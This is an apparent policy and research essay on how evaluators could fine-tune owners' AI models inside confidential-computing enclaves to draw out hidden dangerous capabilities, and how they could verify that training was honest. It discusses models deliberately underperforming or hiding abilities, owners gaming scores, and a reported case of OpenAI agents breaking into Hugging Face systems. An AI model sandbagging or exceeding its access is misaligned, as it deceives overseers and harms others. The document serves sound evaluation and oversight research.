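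Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, timed these commands on a newer GPU, NVIDIA's B300. Issuing one command took 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 microseconds in confidential mode.

Serving software avoids most of this overhead by recording the whole sequence of commands for a token once and replaying it with a single instruction. But vllm-lens has to run its own code after each layer, which replaying a recording would skip, so it turns the recording off. When McCann-Sayles and Verma turned the recording off on the unnamed model without attaching the tool, the overhead of confidential mode rose from 11% (about 0.05 seconds) to 33% (about 0.53 seconds). The tool's own code accounted for only a few percentage points.

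The elicitation methods that edit activations or train parts of attention heads would probably have the same problem, since they also need extra code between layers. McCann-Sayles and Verma think the software could keep the recording for all layers without hooks, but they leave this to future work.

The relative slowdown is greater on faster GPUs, because the computing gets quicker and the encrypted path doesn't. Phala, another company that works on confidential computing, reports that the same serving software slowed by about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. NVIDIA also says that when a model is served on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, the larger source of slowdown is often the delay in submitting work, which affects small pieces of work most.

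### How much memory training needs

The Gemini tests fitted on one GPU, but training needs room for much more than the weights. A common set-up for full fine-tuning stores 16 bytes for every parameter. For Llama-3.3-70B, with its 70.55 billion parameters, this comes to:

| Stored during full fine-tuning | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 141 GB |
| Gradient | 2 | 141 GB |
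| More precise copy of the weights, for small updates | 4 | 282 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 564 GB |
| All together | 16 | 1,129 GB |

This takes at least 15 GPUs of 80 GB each, or two machines with eight GPUs each. Training also has to keep activations from the forward pass until it has computed the gradient. Storing one list of activations per layer for a 2,000-token solution takes 2.6 GB, and training keeps several such lists unless it discards and recomputes them.

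An adapter run needs much less memory. It still has to hold the 141 GB of base weights, but it stores gradients and averages only for the adapter's 33 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, that adds about half a gigabyte. Two 80 GB GPUs could just hold the total, and four would leave reasonable room for activations.

The difference grows with the model. Full fine-tuning of GLM-5.1 would take about 11.9 TB of GPU memory, or eleven machines with eight H200s each. Pour Demain fitted the whole model on one such machine, which has 1,128 GB, so it must have stored the weights at well under two bytes each. At one byte per weight, an adapter run would have roughly 380 GB left for activations and everything else. Some owners already release models in a smaller format. Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model, takes up 594 GB at four bits per weight, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking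 outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*.

The evaluator should be wary if an owner offers to compress a model just to make it fit, because compression can remove some of the ability the test is meant to find. In the tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed Llama scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%. Compression explains only part of that gap, since the two also had different limits on text length. The loss matters less if the owner plans to release the compressed version anyway.

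Reinforcement learning needs more memory than supervised training because the model also has to generate its own attempts. The serving software that generates these attempts stores intermediate results for each one in progress. If it can't share weights with the training software, the enclave also needs a second copy of the model, which takes another 141 GB for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Links between GPUs and between machines

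When a model is spread over several GPUs, they have to exchange partial results after almost every layer. Within one machine, this traffic runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Anyone who can attach equipment to the machine might be able to read any unencrypted data that crosses NVLink.

Verma and Drean explain that on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, confidential mode separates a group of GPUs from the rest of the system but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic. They also treat the switch that connects the GPUs as untrusted, so the GPUs have to add up numbers themselves instead of having the switch do it. Blackwell therefore gives better protection but is slower at some kinds of shared work.

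Encryption itself seems to slow transfers only slightly. On Blackwell, large transfers kept 89% of their normal speed. But every exchange took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds, and the delay was nearly as long on Hopper, where there is nothing to encrypt. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to fixed bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware, though they can't see the exact cause.

Enclaves have only recently been able to include several GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential GPUs could not work together, but Tinfoil (2026) offers enclaves with several GPUs on both Hopper and Blackwell. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not support confidential computing as of October 2025. An owner whose training software runs only on TPUs would have to rewrite it for NVIDIA hardware, and the evaluator couldn't be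 sure that the rewritten version trained equally well.

If training runs across two or more machines, they must also check each other's attestation, agree on keys and encrypt all network traffic between them. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal proprietary information about a model even if nobody could read the messages. Nobody has demonstrated this kind of evaluation across multiple machines.

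Adapter training mostly avoids this problem. If each machine can hold a full copy of the base weights, the machines only need to combine their adapter gradients, which for Llama-3.3-70B are about two thousand times smaller than the gradients for full fine-tuning. If the model fits on one machine, as it often will, the institute can use just one.

### Measured costs of training

Verma and Drean fine-tuned two open-weight models on single machines with eight GPUs, with confidential mode on and off. The last column converts their throughput losses into running time.

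| Model | GPUs | Training | Throughput lost | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 × H200 | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 × H200 | Full | 18.0% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 × B300 | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 × B300 | Full | 21.0% | 27% |

LoRA slows down more because it does less arithmetic per step. It skips the gradients for the frozen weights, roughly a third of the calculation, but the processor still has to send most of the same commands, so the fixed time spent sending them takes up a larger share of each step. Larger batches should reduce that share by adding arithmetic to each step, although an institute with only a few demonstrations can't make its batches very large.

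These figures come from Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the overhead. Tinfoil did only one run in each mode, and most were measured over just 80 to 100 steps. The numbers seem good enough for planning a run on one machine. No comparable measurements appear to exist for large-scale confidential training across many machines.

An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found far worse slowdowns when training models on four GPUs, each with its own copy of the weights. With confidential computing on, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, which has only 1.5 billion parameters.

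In Lee and colleagues' set-up, the GPUs add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, and each GPU decrypts what it receives and encrypts what it sends. Four GPUs need six rounds for each exchange and eight need fourteen, so the encryption overhead grows with the number of GPUs. Training software normally sends gradients in many small chunks while it is still computing the rest, which multiplies the encryption work. When Lee and colleagues combined the gradients into larger chunks, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell to a factor of 3.03.

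This is probably the one earlier paper on several Hopper GPUs that Verma and Drean mention, which they say used emulated drivers. If so, its figures estimate the slowdown from encrypting links in software, whereas real Hopper chips leave the link unencrypted and Blackwell chips encrypt it at close to full speed. The newer figures are the better guide for current hardware. Sending fewer, larger messages still makes sense, particularly between machines, where software may have to do the encryption.

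Even a 48% increase in running time hardly matters for supervised elicitation. One pass of LoRA training over the institute's 600,000 tokens takes about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations on a 70-billion-parameter model. If each of eight GPUs performs 400 trillion operations per second, the pass takes just under a minute. Thirty runs of three passes each would take about 80 minutes normally and just under two hours in confidential mode. Small batches would lengthen both times, but the institute's approvals would still take longer.

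Reinforcement learning could slow down more because it spends much of its time generating text. Verma and Drean tested Kimi K2.6, a newer version of the Kimi model, on eight B300s with serving software that had not been adapted for confidential mode. Confidential mode increased the time per token by 118% for a single short request and by 49% for 32 long requests at once. The institute should therefore run attempts at many tasks in parallel. Adapted software can reduce the slowdown to as little as 1% in some set-ups, but an owner's private serving code may well not be adapted. Any method that samples answers, including the final test, has the same problem.

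A planned change to the hardware path may remove much of this overhead by encrypting data at the edge of each device, without passing it through the bounce buffer. The change still needs support in the Linux kernel and other software.

Workshop Labs, a Tinfoil customer, is building the closest thing to a working confidential fine-tuning service. Tinfoil describes it as a system in which people send in sensitive data to fine-tune open-weight models. The two companies have measured the overhead of further training Kimi K2 Thinking across several Hopper GPUs. Only the data is secret in this service, so it doesn't have to protect a model owner's weights or private training code.

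*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave design for evaluators who need access to a model's internals. It calls the underlying hardware production-ready but says the software layer for evaluators still needs to be built and tested. The hardware claim seems fair for an adapter run on one machine, but too optimistic for full fine-tuning of a very large model.

### Who should host the machine

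Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken some of the guarantees enclaves are supposed to give. This matters most when the owner hosts the machine, because the owner then has the physical access these attacks require and is the party the evaluator is hiding its data from. A successful attack might let the owner read the institute's 300 solutions or produce a valid-looking attestation for software the institute never approved.

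Letting the institute host the machine would put the owner's weights at the same risk. A data centre that belongs to neither party is more sensible, and the 2024 pilot's design allowed for one. The parties should also check who owns the cloud company. Google DeepMind's model ran in Google's cloud, which was convenient for a pilot but would give weak protection to an evaluator that seriously distrusted the owner. If the owner has to host, Blackwell is preferable to Hopper because traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted.

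Neutral hosting doesn't prevent every leak. NVIDIA's security model excludes side channels, as Lee and colleagues note, so attestation gives no assurance about what someone could learn from timing or power use. An owner who hosts the run could also shut down the enclave if the run was going badly for them, then blame a fault. The parties should therefore agree beforehand that an interrupted run counts as unfinished and that the evaluator may repeat it.

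## Is it acceptable for the owner to run the training on the evaluator's data?

An adapter run would fit on confidential hardware today, but someone has to build the software around it, and both sides' lawyers have to approve it. If the water-plant institute instead gave its 300 solutions to the company, the company's engineers could start training almost immediately. Whether this is acceptable depends mainly on how much damage the solutions could do in the company's hands and whether the institute plans to rely on a low score.

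### Why let the owner do it?

The owner already has training software that works on its model and staff who know which settings suit it. When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to look for dangerous abilities, they used the reinforcement-learning software that the company uses for its reasoning models. They set out to imitate an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, which few outside evaluators could match.

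Open owner-run training also requires very little from the owner. The weights stay where they are, and no outsider's code runs next to them. The parties need a confidentiality agreement and a safe way to send files.

Speed matters because outside tests are usually short. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. A week is too short to negotiate the use of an enclave and then train the model in it.

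At least one evaluator already seems to trust a developer with sensitive test material. OpenAI tests its own models on 350 held-out virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Handing over demonstrations too would require more trust, especially if they contain working attacks.

### What could go wrong

Once the company's staff can read the solutions, somebody might add them to the training data for the next model. This could happen by accident if an engineer left the files in a shared folder that another team later collected. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks because of such contamination. A dishonest company could also use the solutions to teach its next model to fail at water-plant tasks without weakening its ability to attack other systems.

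The training could also go badly, and the institute would struggle to tell why. In a side experiment on security puzzles, Wallace and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train gpt-oss on successful attempts by an in-house model that preceded OpenAI's o3. They saw no improvement, even after having gpt-oss reword the attempts in its own style. The model may have had no hidden ability to reveal, or the examples may still not have suited it. An institute told only that its solutions had made no difference would face the same uncertainty, and it also wouldn't know how hard the company had tried.

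The company could also train several times and report only the run with the lowest score. Niyigaba and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's scores on MMLU averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If scores with that spread follow a bell curve, the lowest of five runs would be about 42% on average, so the company could lower the reported result by about 22 points without falsifying anything.

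Records can be incomplete even when the owner cooperates. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents came to break into Hugging Face's systems. Reuters reported that the work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

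An owner normally gains from a low score, since a high one may delay or block a release. So if the owner trains the model and it scores high, the institute can probably believe the result, as long as the owner hasn't seen the test itself. A low score is much weaker evidence.

### What an enclave would change

If the company runs the training inside an enclave, it can't reuse the solutions, as long as the fine-tuned weights and detailed logs stay inside. But the enclave doesn't ensure the training is done well, because the company still writes the trainer and recommends the settings. It could practice on its own examples first, find settings that barely change the model, and use them in the enclave. Honest mistakes also become harder to fix.

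Selective reporting becomes easier to prevent only if the parties plan for it, for example by having the enclave number every run and release every score. Even then, a company that decides when runs start and stop could abandon a run that was revealing too much of the model's capability.

A sealed enclave also makes some effective methods harder to use. The biology version of gpt-oss improved mostly because it stopped refusing and because it had a web browser. The enclave has no web connection, and if it had one, every search query would carry out some of the evaluator's material. The owner could load a saved collection of web pages instead, but someone would have to guess which pages the model would need.

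### How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss

The gpt-oss study is probably the most detailed public account of an owner training its own model to find out how dangerous it could become. OpenAI wanted to know what an attacker could do with the model's weights before it released them. Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters. They first used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

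For biology, they trained the model with a web browser on several kinds of material:

- public question sets on biology and chemistry;
- in-house sets, including one on practical laboratory know-how built with the firm Gryphon Scientific;
- laboratory protocols from the internet in which o3 had planted errors for the model to find;
- the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product.

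For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag exercises of high-school, college and unclassified difficulty, which the model attempted with a terminal and a browser. To stop the model from looking up answers, OpenAI had o3 list websites that contained solutions, then blocked them. It used the score on Cybench, a separate public benchmark, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. OpenAI published only an outline of the procedure to avoid instructing attackers.

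Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially. On long written questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, despite extra training data for that task. It beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others.

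Gryphon Scientific helped write the long written questions, the one test on which the model beat o3, and some of the training material. OpenAI describes the test on which the model beat o3 as unpublished and uncontaminated, and much of the gain on the written questions came from the model answering them at all. Training data and test questions from the same source may still resemble each other more than either resembles what an attacker would need.

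After the cybersecurity training, the model scored only slightly higher on the professional exercises, within the margin of error, and it solved none of the five simulated networks without hints. It did not try the browser in 74% of cases. Most of its failures were general, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Letting the model choose among several candidate actions at each step added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the exercises.

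They acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full capability, because their training sets were small and their tools basic. For example, the exercises covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown software flaws. A determined attacker with better data might draw out more.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details about the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) also lists transcripts from OpenAI's o4-mini, on which the company had first tried the method. Because o4-mini's weights are not public, it is closer to the water-plant case than gpt-oss is, although OpenAI still owned the model and the training process.

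The review improved the training. METR recommended biology data that looked more like the protocol test, and OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six of those as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth. METR writes that OpenAI adopted nine of its recommendations in total, but its table adds up to eight. OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

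SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model itself, using standard benchmarks, longer design tasks and manual probing. It found the model generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then a leading open-weight model, but less reliable than o3. An outsider can therefore measure the result of the owner's training without doing the training, but can't tell from such tests whether a different training run would have produced a more capable model.

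The reviewers could not check everything. METR does not list training logs or a chance to repeat a run among what it was given. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. So METR could judge whether the training was strong, but not whether the resulting score was low enough. METR wrote its review under a confidentiality agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. It says its conclusions did not change.

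The review fits the role that *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) gives outsiders, which is to confirm or add to the evidence for OpenAI's safety claims. That works fairly well when the owner wants to know the answer. OpenAI had a particular reason to be thorough in fine-tuning gpt-oss, because anyone could download the model after its release, fine-tune it again, and might show within weeks that OpenAI's own training had been weak. The owner of a secret model doesn't face that risk, so the institute shouldn't assume that the owner would train as hard.

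### Models without refusals

Developers more often give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained not to refuse. OpenAI has made such versions of several models, including ChatGPT agent, and Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 for comparison. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it API access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, along with the model's raw reasoning. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints and the versions it was considering for launch.

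A helpful-only model requires no data from the evaluator, so it avoids the dispute over who may read what. In the water-plant test, it would remove the refusals, but it probably wouldn't fix the badly formatted answers, the attempts the model abandons early, or deliberate underperformance. Charnock and colleagues class access to a helpful-only model as black-box access, the same level as ordinary querying, because the evaluator sees only the model's outputs.

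OpenAI's 2026 playbook discusses how to bring out a model's full ability through better tools, software and computing budgets, but does not mention fine-tuning. In one UK AISI test it cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still climbing. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure". By that standard, an evaluator who leaves out fine-tuning should describe the score as a lower bound whenever a thief or customer could fine-tune the model.

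### What evaluators can do now

Evaluators have wanted to do their own fine-tuning for years. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a statement from the time of GPT-4's launch that ARC, METR's predecessor, would itself have to fine-tune the model before anyone could reliably judge its risky abilities. More than three years later, METR's list of its work, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes many reviews, evaluations and tests of monitoring systems, but nothing described as a fine-tuning run by METR.

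METR's access has grown in other ways. According to Reuters, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

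Neither report mentions fine-tuning. METR has tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, so it may be able to fine-tune the model if they can. The ban on seeing the architecture wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because an evaluator can direct training through an interface like Tinker's without knowing how the layers fit together. But METR would have to leave the adapter files unopened, since their dimensions reveal part of the architecture.

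An evaluator working on the owner's machines could direct the training but could not keep its examples secret from the owner. METR's staff work on Anthropic's machines, where the company could presumably read any file they used. Reuters reported that AI companies and evaluators were discussing whether company employees should observe outside teams to stop trade secrets from leaking. An observer watching the institute's specialists prepare a training run would also see the attacks.

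OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The newsletter thezvi quotes the company as offering them model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on the work. Most of the planned work tests whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, not how well models perform dangerous tasks. METR's work comes closest to fine-tuning. It can design "elicitation experiments" on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but the access listed for that work consists of sampling from checkpoints and reading records. Apollo and Transluce will receive tools and computing power for independent testing, which might include training.

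Three safety researchers, recently dismissed by OpenAI, objected that these terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. A bigger problem for the water-plant institute is that even employee-level access would not protect an evaluator's secrets.

### What the rules require

The EU code of practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but that the code doesn't specify what these terms mean in practice. On their reading, providing a helpful-only model could satisfy best practice, while fine-tuning on the evaluator's data is state of the art. They suggest best practice for minor updates and the state of the art for significantly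 more capable models, though they expect these standards to change.

It is also unclear whether owner-run training would count as access to fine-tuning. An owner might argue that training on the institute's data and handing over the result gives the institute everything it needs. The institute could reply that it has access to a fine-tuned model but not to fine-tuning, because it can't change the data after seeing the first score. The institute's view seems closer to Charnock and colleagues' wording, which describes an *ability* to fine-tune on custom data.

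American policy is even less specific. In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a one-page White House accord with four measures, one of which is independent evaluation. Reuters notes that the accord doesn't set out how evaluators should carry out their reviews.

### Would this work between rivals or states?

The current agreements depend on the parties wanting to work together again. A company chooses its evaluators, and an evaluator that leaked secrets would lose its access everywhere. This arrangement also gives the company some influence over what evaluators tell it. METR and Redwood Research stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had influenced some of their decisions in writing it.

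Much of this no longer works when the owner and evaluator are rivals. Reuters describes proposals to bar an evaluator's staff from working inside two AI companies at once. If companies worry this much about evaluators they picked themselves, they are unlikely to admit a competitor's staff. The competitor would be just as reluctant to share expert solutions, which the owner could use to improve its own product. A contract might forbid this, but the competitor would have trouble proving that a few hundred examples had gone into a training set of trillions of tokens.

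A government's data may be too dangerous to give to a foreign company. Working attacks on water plants, for example, could reach the company's own government, and suing for breach of contract afterwards would not help much. An enclave on neutral ground would be better, but the evaluating government would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If it suspects the manufacturer of working with the other side, it has little reason to believe an attestation report. Fine-tuning between hostile states may therefore have to wait for hardware that both sides can inspect.

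### Keeping the training examples apart from the test

The institute can reduce the damage from disclosure by writing separate examples for training and testing, and giving the owner only the training set. Wallace and colleagues did something similar with their security exercises. They used easier ones for training, Cybench to decide when to stop training, and harder ones for the final score. They removed Cybench exercises that overlapped with their other sets, and did not report the fine-tuned model's scores on the high-school and college exercises it had trained on.

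The training examples have to resemble the test, as Oak's case showed in the auditing games. METR followed the same reasoning when it advised OpenAI to use data closer to the protocol test. This is a problem because the more useful a training set is for elicitation, the more the owner can learn about the test from it.

Splitting the examples therefore keeps the exact test questions secret but still reveals the kind of task. A company that kept the 300 solutions could train its next model on them, and that model might do better on the 150 secret tasks without having seen any of them. The improvement could be real, but the institute would no longer be measuring what the model could do without special preparation, and the company would have a more dangerous model.

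The institute could instead disclose as few examples as possible and never use them again. Experiments with locked models suggest that sixteen demonstrations are often enough for tasks with long answers. If a specialist needs two days to write each solution, the institute would lose 32 days of work by disclosing sixteen, compared with 600 for all 300. The sixteen should use attack methods that are already public where possible, and no method that appears in only one of the secret tasks. A small set could still fail to bring out an ability, so it works better as a first attempt than as a final test.

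### Which arrangement for which test

| Situation | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| The evaluator mainly wants refusals removed | The owner supplies a helpful-only version |
| The examples are public, or the evaluator can afford to give them up | Open owner-run training |
| The examples are dangerous or the evaluator will reuse them, and it trusts the owner to train well | Enclosed owner-run training |
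| The owner would benefit from a low score, and a release decision depends on it | Evaluator-directed training inside an enclave |
| Someone suspects that the owner or the model is hiding an ability | Evaluator-directed training inside an enclave |
| The parties are rivals or states | Evaluator-directed training on neutral hardware, if they both trust the chip |

Evaluator-directed training still runs on the owner's software, so it also needs checks that each step did what the evaluator asked. It only helps if the evaluator knows how to train models. An institute without staff who can do this might get a better result by letting a cooperative owner run the training than by directing it itself.

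The water-plant institute could combine these arrangements by giving the company sixteen solutions it is willing to lose, letting the company train openly, and then having it load the resulting model into an enclave for the 150 secret tasks. The Gemini pilots have already demonstrated this kind of enclave run. If the score rises from nine to seventy, the institute will have learned that the model is dangerous and can start discussing safeguards without building anything more. If the score stays at nine, the institute will need the other 284 solutions, an enclave to train in, and control over the training.

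## How can the evaluator check that the owner trained as agreed?

Suppose the water-plant institute gets all of that, trains on all its solutions, and the score still stays at nine. The model may have nothing more to show. But the score would look the same if the company had loaded a different model, left out most of the solutions, or used software that barely trains. Before relying on a low score, the institute needs evidence for four separate claims:

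- the company loaded the right base model, meaning the one it plans to release;
- the training used the agreed data, with nothing left out or added;
- the agreed procedure ran, with the agreed settings and number of steps;
- the training was good enough to reveal the ability if the model has it.

Researchers designed most of the available checks for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. These checks cover the first three claims. A customer can judge the quality of the training by using the model, but the institute can't, because it doesn't know how well the model should perform.

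| Method | What it involves | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Planted controls | Adding made-up facts to the data and asking about them later | Some training on the data took place |
| Locked-model test | Putting a model with a known hidden ability through the same software | The software can reveal at least one hidden ability |
| Attested training | Having the enclave record hashes of everything that went into the run | Base model, data and procedure |
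| Memorisation tests | Comparing the loss on training examples with the loss on unseen ones | Most of the data was used |
| Recomputation | Repeating some or all of the steps | Base model, data and procedure, for the repeated steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proving mathematically that each step followed the rules | Base model, data and procedure |

### Planted controls

The institute could invent 100 facts, such as the colour of the maintenance tag on each of 100 imaginary valves, picking each colour at random from four options. It would add these facts to the training data and, after training, ask the model a multiple-choice question about each one. A model that never saw the facts should get about 25 right.

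The chance of a much higher score by luck is tiny. If a model guesses each of *n* questions correctly with probability *p*, its chance of getting a share *a* or more right (for *a* above *p*) is at most

exp(−*n*[*a* ln(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*))]).

With *n* = 100, *p* = 0.25 and *a* = 0.6, the part in square brackets is 0.274, so the chance of 60 or more correct answers is at most *e*<sup>−27.4</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. The exact chance is about ten times smaller.

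A score of 60 proves that the model learned some of the facts, but not that the company used all the data. A model that has learned a fraction *f* of the facts and guesses the rest should get 100*f* + 25(1 − *f*) right, so a model that had learned only 47 of them could score 60. The institute could demand 95 instead, which would require learning about 93 facts. But a company that trained as agreed might miss that target, because arbitrary facts can take many repetitions to learn. The institute could roughly estimate what score to expect by first training an open-weight model on the same facts with the same settings.

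The facts also have to be hard to separate from the solutions. If they are in a separate file, hidden training code could train the model on that file and skip the solutions. It would be safer to put one fact in each of 100 solutions, perhaps as an equipment label mentioned in passing.

Even a perfect score would show only that the model learned 100 labels. Remembering a label takes a different ability from breaking into a controller, so a model could learn every label while still hiding its skill at attacks. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out a similar limit in VTUNE, which plants hidden triggers in the training data and looks for them afterwards. VTUNE catches only a provider that skipped fine-tuning altogether.

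The institute could learn somewhat more by adding a new skill to the training data. It might invent a small control language, include 50 worked problems in that language, and test the model on new ones. Success would show that the training can teach a skill that carries over to new problems, but still not that it suits the water-plant tasks.

### Locked models as a test of the pipeline

The institute could test the quality of the training more directly with a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. It would train this model with the same attested software and settings, then measure how much of the hidden ability comes back. If training closes most of the gap between the scores with and without the password, the software can reveal at least one hidden ability. If the gap hardly narrows, a low score on the real model would be very weak evidence that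 it lacks the ability being tested.

This is a proposal, and no published enclave evaluation has included such a test.

The simplest control is a locked open-weight model, but the company's software could recognise it by its dimensions and train it properly while training the real model badly. Even an honest company could get this result, since settings that suit one model may not suit another. A locked copy of the company's own model would be a better control. If the institute directs the training, it could make the copy inside the enclave by training a lock into the model and merging it into the weights, then try to undo the lock. The copy would have the same dimensions as the original, although a company determined to cheat could still write the original's fingerprint into its software to tell the two apart.

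Success with the locked copy would not guarantee success with the real model. If the real model already had a hidden ability, the copy would have both the original mechanism hiding it and the institute's lock, and the pipeline could remove only the lock. The company might also have hardened the original against fine-tuning in a way the lock doesn't test.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that making evaluations withstand models trained to underperform is "a very difficult open problem". They think special hardware might verify that nobody had trained a model this way, but that this would be hard to do while keeping the training private. The locked-model test is therefore most useful when it fails, because the institute then knows to fix the pipeline before drawing any conclusion.

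### Attested training

An enclave can supply good evidence for the other three claims, but ordinary attestation is not enough. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that attestation covers only the software loaded at launch. The weights, data and settings are usually loaded later, so the training software has to record them.

The evaluator can check this with commitments. To commit to an item, a party attaches a long random number, called a salt, and hashes the two together. Once the party has handed over the hash, it can't swap the item without being caught. The salt keeps the item secret even if the item would be easy to guess. Without the salt, if only ten step sizes were plausible, anyone could hash all ten and see which one matched.

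An attested run could work as follows:

1. The company commits to its base weights before it receives anything from the institute.
2. The institute commits to its solutions and planted facts, and both sides commit to the settings.
3. Each side commits to a random number. The enclave combines the two into a seed, which fixes the order of the data and the adapter's starting values.
4. The enclave hashes everything it receives and refuses to start if any hash is wrong.
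5. After training, the enclave hashes the adapter and signs a record containing the run number, the hashes of all the inputs, the number of steps and the hash of the adapter.
6. Before the test, the enclave checks that it has loaded the same base weights and the same adapter.

The joint seed is needed because results can vary so much between runs. If the company chose the seed alone, it could try many in private and submit one that trains badly. The final step resembles a design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), where the enclave hashes the base model and its adapter together at startup. The enclave's later signed statements all refer to that hash, so a verifier can tell which model produced an answer.

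The record shows that every run started from the same weights, but not that the company will release those weights. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider has published a trusted hash of its base model. To prove that it released the same weights, the company would have to serve the released model from an enclave that reports the same hash, or let an inspector hash the copy in production. If the company compresses the model before release, the hashes will differ even if nobody has cheated.

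The record also can't show what secret code does. If the company's trainer multiplies every gradient by zero, the enclave will still sign a valid record of a useless run. The institute could catch this without reading the trainer's code. A separate program moves the adapter a small distance ε in a random direction *u* and measures how much the loss changes. The change should be about ε(*g*·*u*), where *g* is the gradient that the trainer reports. If *g*·*u* is 2 and ε is 0.01, the loss should rise by about 0.02. This check uses only the code that runs the model forwards, which the final test needs anyway. Nobody seems to have tried it in an enclave, and rounding errors could make such small changes hard to measure.

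The dataset is also harder to verify in larger runs, where training is spread over many chips and only some of them handle the input. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists how to do this as an open question. Training an adapter on one machine mostly avoids the problem.

### Proof-of-learning and its critics

If the company trains on its ordinary machines, there is no enclave to attest to the run, so the institute has to check the company's records afterwards. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the trainer save the weights every *k* steps and record which examples it used, their hashes and the settings. A verifier then finds where the weights changed most between consecutive saved copies, repeats those *k* steps, and accepts them if the result is within a distance δ of the later copy.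 The verifier needs this tolerance because two honest runs rarely produce exactly the same weights.

Proof-of-learning was meant to show that somebody had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over who owns it. Faking a proof was supposed to take at least as much work as the training, but *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that it could take less. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that false proofs take little work to generate.

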